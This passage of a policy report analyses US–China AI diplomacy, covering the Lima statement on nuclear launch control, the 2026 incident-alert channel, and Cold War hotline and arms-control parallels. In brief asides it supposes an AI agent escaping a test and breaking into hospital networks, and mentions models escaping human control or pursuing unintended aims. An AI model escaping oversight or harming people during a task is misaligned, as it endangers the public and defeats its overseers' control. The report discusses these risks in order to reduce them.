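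Neither government has defined "human control". On a strict reading, a president who approves a recommendation he has no time to question does not control the decision, so the statement would also affect how armed forces may use AI for warning and advice. On a lenient reading, his approval is enough. It is also unclear whether a leader could decide in advance that a machine should retaliate if an attack killed him, because a person would have made that choice but nobody would control the launch when it happened.

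### What the statement was worth

In Lima, Sullivan made modest claims for the statement. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters, adding that the two countries were now "building a foundation" for work on nuclear risk and AI safety. He saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not believe that anyone was about to hand launch decisions to AI. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, which he described as the practices that help countries avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which limits the number and deployment of weapons.

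Before Lima, Scharre had called human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" if the two countries wanted to agree on anything about military AI. He was right that the principle was easy to accept, since no leader is likely to want a machine to take this power from him. But MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that Lima was the first time China had made the statement. Officials and scholars could now quote Xi's position back to Beijing, which they could not do in May.

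Little else would make either government keep the promise. Sullivan called it an "agreement", but MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was a mutual declaration, in which neither side's restraint depended on the other's. There is no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for breaking the promise. Verification would be very hard in any case, because each government would have to let the other examine some of its most secret systems, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

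MacCarthy and Schonander consider the arrangement a good model for other understandings on AI, because each country does what it already thinks wise. That works well for the launch decision. It would work less well for warning and assessment, which the Lima statement does not cover. A government that fears a surprise attack has a strong reason to use faster machines for those steps, and may worry about falling behind if it holds back alone.

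Sullivan said that further steps would be up to China and that he had received no assurances from the incoming Trump administration. VOV World (2024) reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

### How far Geneva contributed

The White House gave the Geneva talks some of the credit, describing the AI commitments in its readout as "building on a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and on the two UN resolutions. But the negotiation over nuclear decisions was already under way when the delegations met, and a week after the talks RSIS was still proposing human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds.

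Most of the work probably went through Sullivan and Wang, who met repeatedly in 2023 and 2024 and prepared the presidents' meetings. The two defense ministers also met in Singapore on 31 May, with nuclear weapons on the agenda, as Liang and Kuramitsu reported.

The AI dialogue may also have helped less directly, by letting the two governments agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons that would have stalled in arms control talks. By July, China had tied nuclear arms control to Taiwan and stopped discussing it, yet in August it agreed to another round of talks on AI. The White House placed the sentence in the paragraph on AI, and Xinhua reported it under a headline about AI cooperation.

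## The 2026 talks and the comparison with Cold War arms control

The second round of AI talks that Sullivan and Wang had agreed on in August 2024 did not take place before Biden left office in January 2025. During the transition, Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he recalls that the new administration showed little interest and took a "far more laissez-faire" view. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of the dialogue to staffing, because diplomats and NSC staff had run the Geneva talks rather than agencies with technical expertise and authority over frontier models. Lack of interest seems the better explanation, since Trump could have put new people in charge of the dialogue, as he did in 2026, though the staffing may explain how easily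 it disappeared.

By early 2026 Chinese specialists were calling for cooperation again. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed reviving the official dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China.

Washington's interest returned in April. On the 7th, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that the company would not release the model publicly. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, alarmed after meeting the heads of large American banks, advised colleagues that the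 government should review future models before release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had also prompted quiet discussions with Beijing about an emergency channel.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement four days later. Bessent described a narrower purpose, a protocol on good practice to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin for eighteen weeks.

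### New York and Washington

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. All four were in charge of trade, unlike the leaders of the Geneva delegations. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

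Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which the American terms had also excluded in 2024. The Chinese officials did not say at the time whether they accepted the proposal.

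By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, China and the United States had agreed on an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American text is almost the same, except that it calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both governments promised a "next exchange", which implies that they counted their New York meeting as the first. The White House scheduled the next one "by November" and China "in November", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

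### The incident channel

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and begins breaking into Chinese hospital networks. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States and suspect its government. Washington could use the channel to tell them promptly that the attack was accidental and how to stop it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

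The governments would need to agree in advance on when to send such a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose. The most detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state television, in a post titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?"). Citing people involved in the negotiations, the post said the September talks had been short of time and left the specifics for November. Officials still had to define a "major risk" and decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what would happen if a government failed to report one.

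On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

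### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI at the same gathering.

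The next day Bessent was more specific, saying on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Neither government included this in a written statement after the meeting, so his account is the only evidence of what they agreed.

Bessent's wording also varied. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he went on to say that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that selects and destroys a truck by itself has made a military decision, but few officers would call the strike a major operation. The drone would therefore break the agreement as Bessent first described it, but probably not as he described it later.

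Either version would be broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Lima statement calls for human "control", a stronger word than "involved", and both governments published it.

By early December neither government had announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue, though they may have counted the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. Neither had confirmed that the incident channel was working. The presidents were due to have another chance to discuss both issues at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

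### Strategic stability and three Cold War agreements

Comparisons with the Cold War usually depend on the idea of strategic stability, a state in which neither nuclear power has reason to strike first or race for an advantage. This requires both countries to be able to retaliate after the worst possible attack. Striking first would then gain neither of them anything, and a leader who received an uncertain warning of attack would not have to respond immediately. A new technology can upset this balance by making one side doubt that its weapons, or the network that carries its orders, would survive an attack.

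In 2026 the Chinese government used the phrase "strategic stability" much more loosely. Its "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" covers tariffs, drug enforcement and Iran, so when the two presidents endorsed it in September, they were not making an agreement about nuclear forces.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried several ways to make nuclear war less likely, three of which are most relevant to AI.

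The first hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963, diplomats from the two countries signed a memorandum in Geneva creating a direct line between their capitals. The line, nicknamed the "red telephone", carried printed text between teletype terminals. Each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, and operators tested the line around the clock. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate.

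The strategic arms limitation talks, or SALT, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One limited each country to two missile defense sites with 100 interceptors apiece. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Each side checked compliance mainly with its own satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what those satellites were looking for. The closest Cold War counterpart to Bessent's proposal is an earlier agreement from the same talks, reached in September 1971, under which each government would immediately warn the other of an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

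The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with ships and aircraft that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It did not limit the size of either navy. Commanders agreed to keep their distance, to stop aiming guns and missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

Only SALT was arms control in the strict sense. The other two were risk reduction, and the 2026 talks resemble them more closely.

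### How far the comparison holds

| | Cold War agreements | Geneva talks, 2024 | Talks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view of the danger | Nuclear war, including by accident | General agreement that AI has risks | Misuse by non-state actors, serious incidents |
| Something to count | Launchers and interceptors | Nothing | Nothing |
| Verification | Mainly satellites | None | None |
| Emergency line | Working from August 1963 | None | Agreed, operation unconfirmed |
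| Protection from other disputes | Partial | Ended with the change of president | Tied to trade talks |

Sullivan thinks the comparison has "some merit", but he identifies five differences between AI and nuclear weapons. These differences affect nearly every row of the table.

After the Cuban missile crisis, leaders in Washington and Moscow had seen the same danger, but the danger from AI is still disputed. Sullivan points out that some experts expect AI to spread over decades like an ordinary technology, while others expect superintelligence within a few years. He also notes that arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, whereas AI adds threats from terrorists, criminals and systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. These added threats could make diplomacy easier because they endanger both the United States and China.

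The two governments' views had changed since 2024 but had not simply converged. In Geneva, Chinese officials had treated runaway AI as an academic matter. Two years later, Yuyuan Tantian listed models escaping human control among the incidents to report. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the American president had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

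SALT could limit launchers because they were large, few and had no other use. Sullivan observes that the same AI model can advance research and help kill people, without the clear line that separates a power station from a bomb. Chips are easier to count than models. One proposal, "Plan A", would have both countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. But a limit on chips would also restrict hospitals, banks and factories, and better algorithms could get more from the same chips. SALT had a similar weakness. It froze launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile.

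Verification is even harder, because satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what a model can do. Sullivan adds that competing private companies build the technology in the United States, so a government may not know what exists even in its own country. A June 2026 executive order invites American developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but does not require them to. An American president could hardly promise China inspections that he cannot require American companies to accept. The government's limited knowledge could also weaken the incident channel, since officials cannot report an accident that a company has not told them about.

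An emergency line is technically simple, but each side has to be willing to answer it. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studies AI policy, cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Days later, China's defense ministry said that the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a call by shooting the balloon down. Kimmel fears that an AI channel could go unused in the same way. An AI incident grave enough to need the channel would probably also cause a political quarrel. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which suggests that both saw the problem.

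Other disputes also disrupted Cold War talks. Johnson had planned to announce the SALT talks in August 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed their opening by fifteen months. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the Senate from approving a second SALT treaty in 1980. The American and Soviet navies, however, kept up their contacts under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their officers shared a practical problem and had less reason than politicians to break off contact.

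Placing AI within the trade consultations gives it regular meetings and a sponsor, Bessent, who is close to the president. It also exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months at the September summit, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In 2022 China cut off military, law enforcement and climate dialogues with the US after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

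### Limits, red lines or technical exchange

American specialists disagree about how much the dialogue should try to achieve. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants it to seek agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. There is a good case for this if the danger comes from the race itself, because neither a hotline nor an exchange of advice would slow the race.

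Kimmel doubts that China would agree. He thinks Beijing is building toward nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from a weaker position, and would see limits on AI as a covert way to contain its rise. Soviet history supports his view. In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected Johnson's appeal to limit missile defenses, and the Soviet Union entered SALT only when it had about as many land-based missiles as the United States. This is a problem for McGuire's case for tighter export controls, because a longer American lead would give Beijing more reason to delay an agreement.

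The same history suggests that a country that is behind can still make smaller agreements. The Soviet Union accepted the hotline in 1963, when it had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and a hotline, unlike a limit on missiles, does not keep the weaker side behind.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposes a crisis mechanism that would go further than dialogue but not as far as arms control. It would set red lines around AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Some Chinese experts want something similar. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers agreed red lines essential because he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control is unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting and early warning, as long as the United States does not write the rules alone.

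MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides must build some trust before they can agree on red lines. They propose regular meetings where technical experts would compare how they test models and work to reduce a few specific dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons. They would also allow urgent contact between meetings, which brings their proposal closer to Triolo's. They and Triolo disagree mainly over whether officials should negotiate common thresholds now.

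Their approach has the best chance of surviving, but it may not do what Bessent wanted in May, which was to keep powerful AI away from non-state actors. Most leading Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and alter them. MacCarthy and Schonander would have experts work on making such models safer, but would not press China to restrict them. If safeguards on a downloaded model remain easy to remove, exchanging good practice will not stop terrorists from using it.

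Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel polled thirteen people on what official talks could accomplish. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 dialogues. They scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance of meaningful progress. Both groups considered cooperation valuable. But the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

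Kimmel found the participants mostly through his own contacts, and the groups were so small that one or two people could have changed the result. The poll is better evidence of how experienced negotiators think than of what China would accept. Even the two topics they favored face obstacles. The September announcement did not mention nuclear risk. Joint work on software flaws might require giving Chinese institutions access to the best American models, which Triolo calls "politically radioactive" in Washington.
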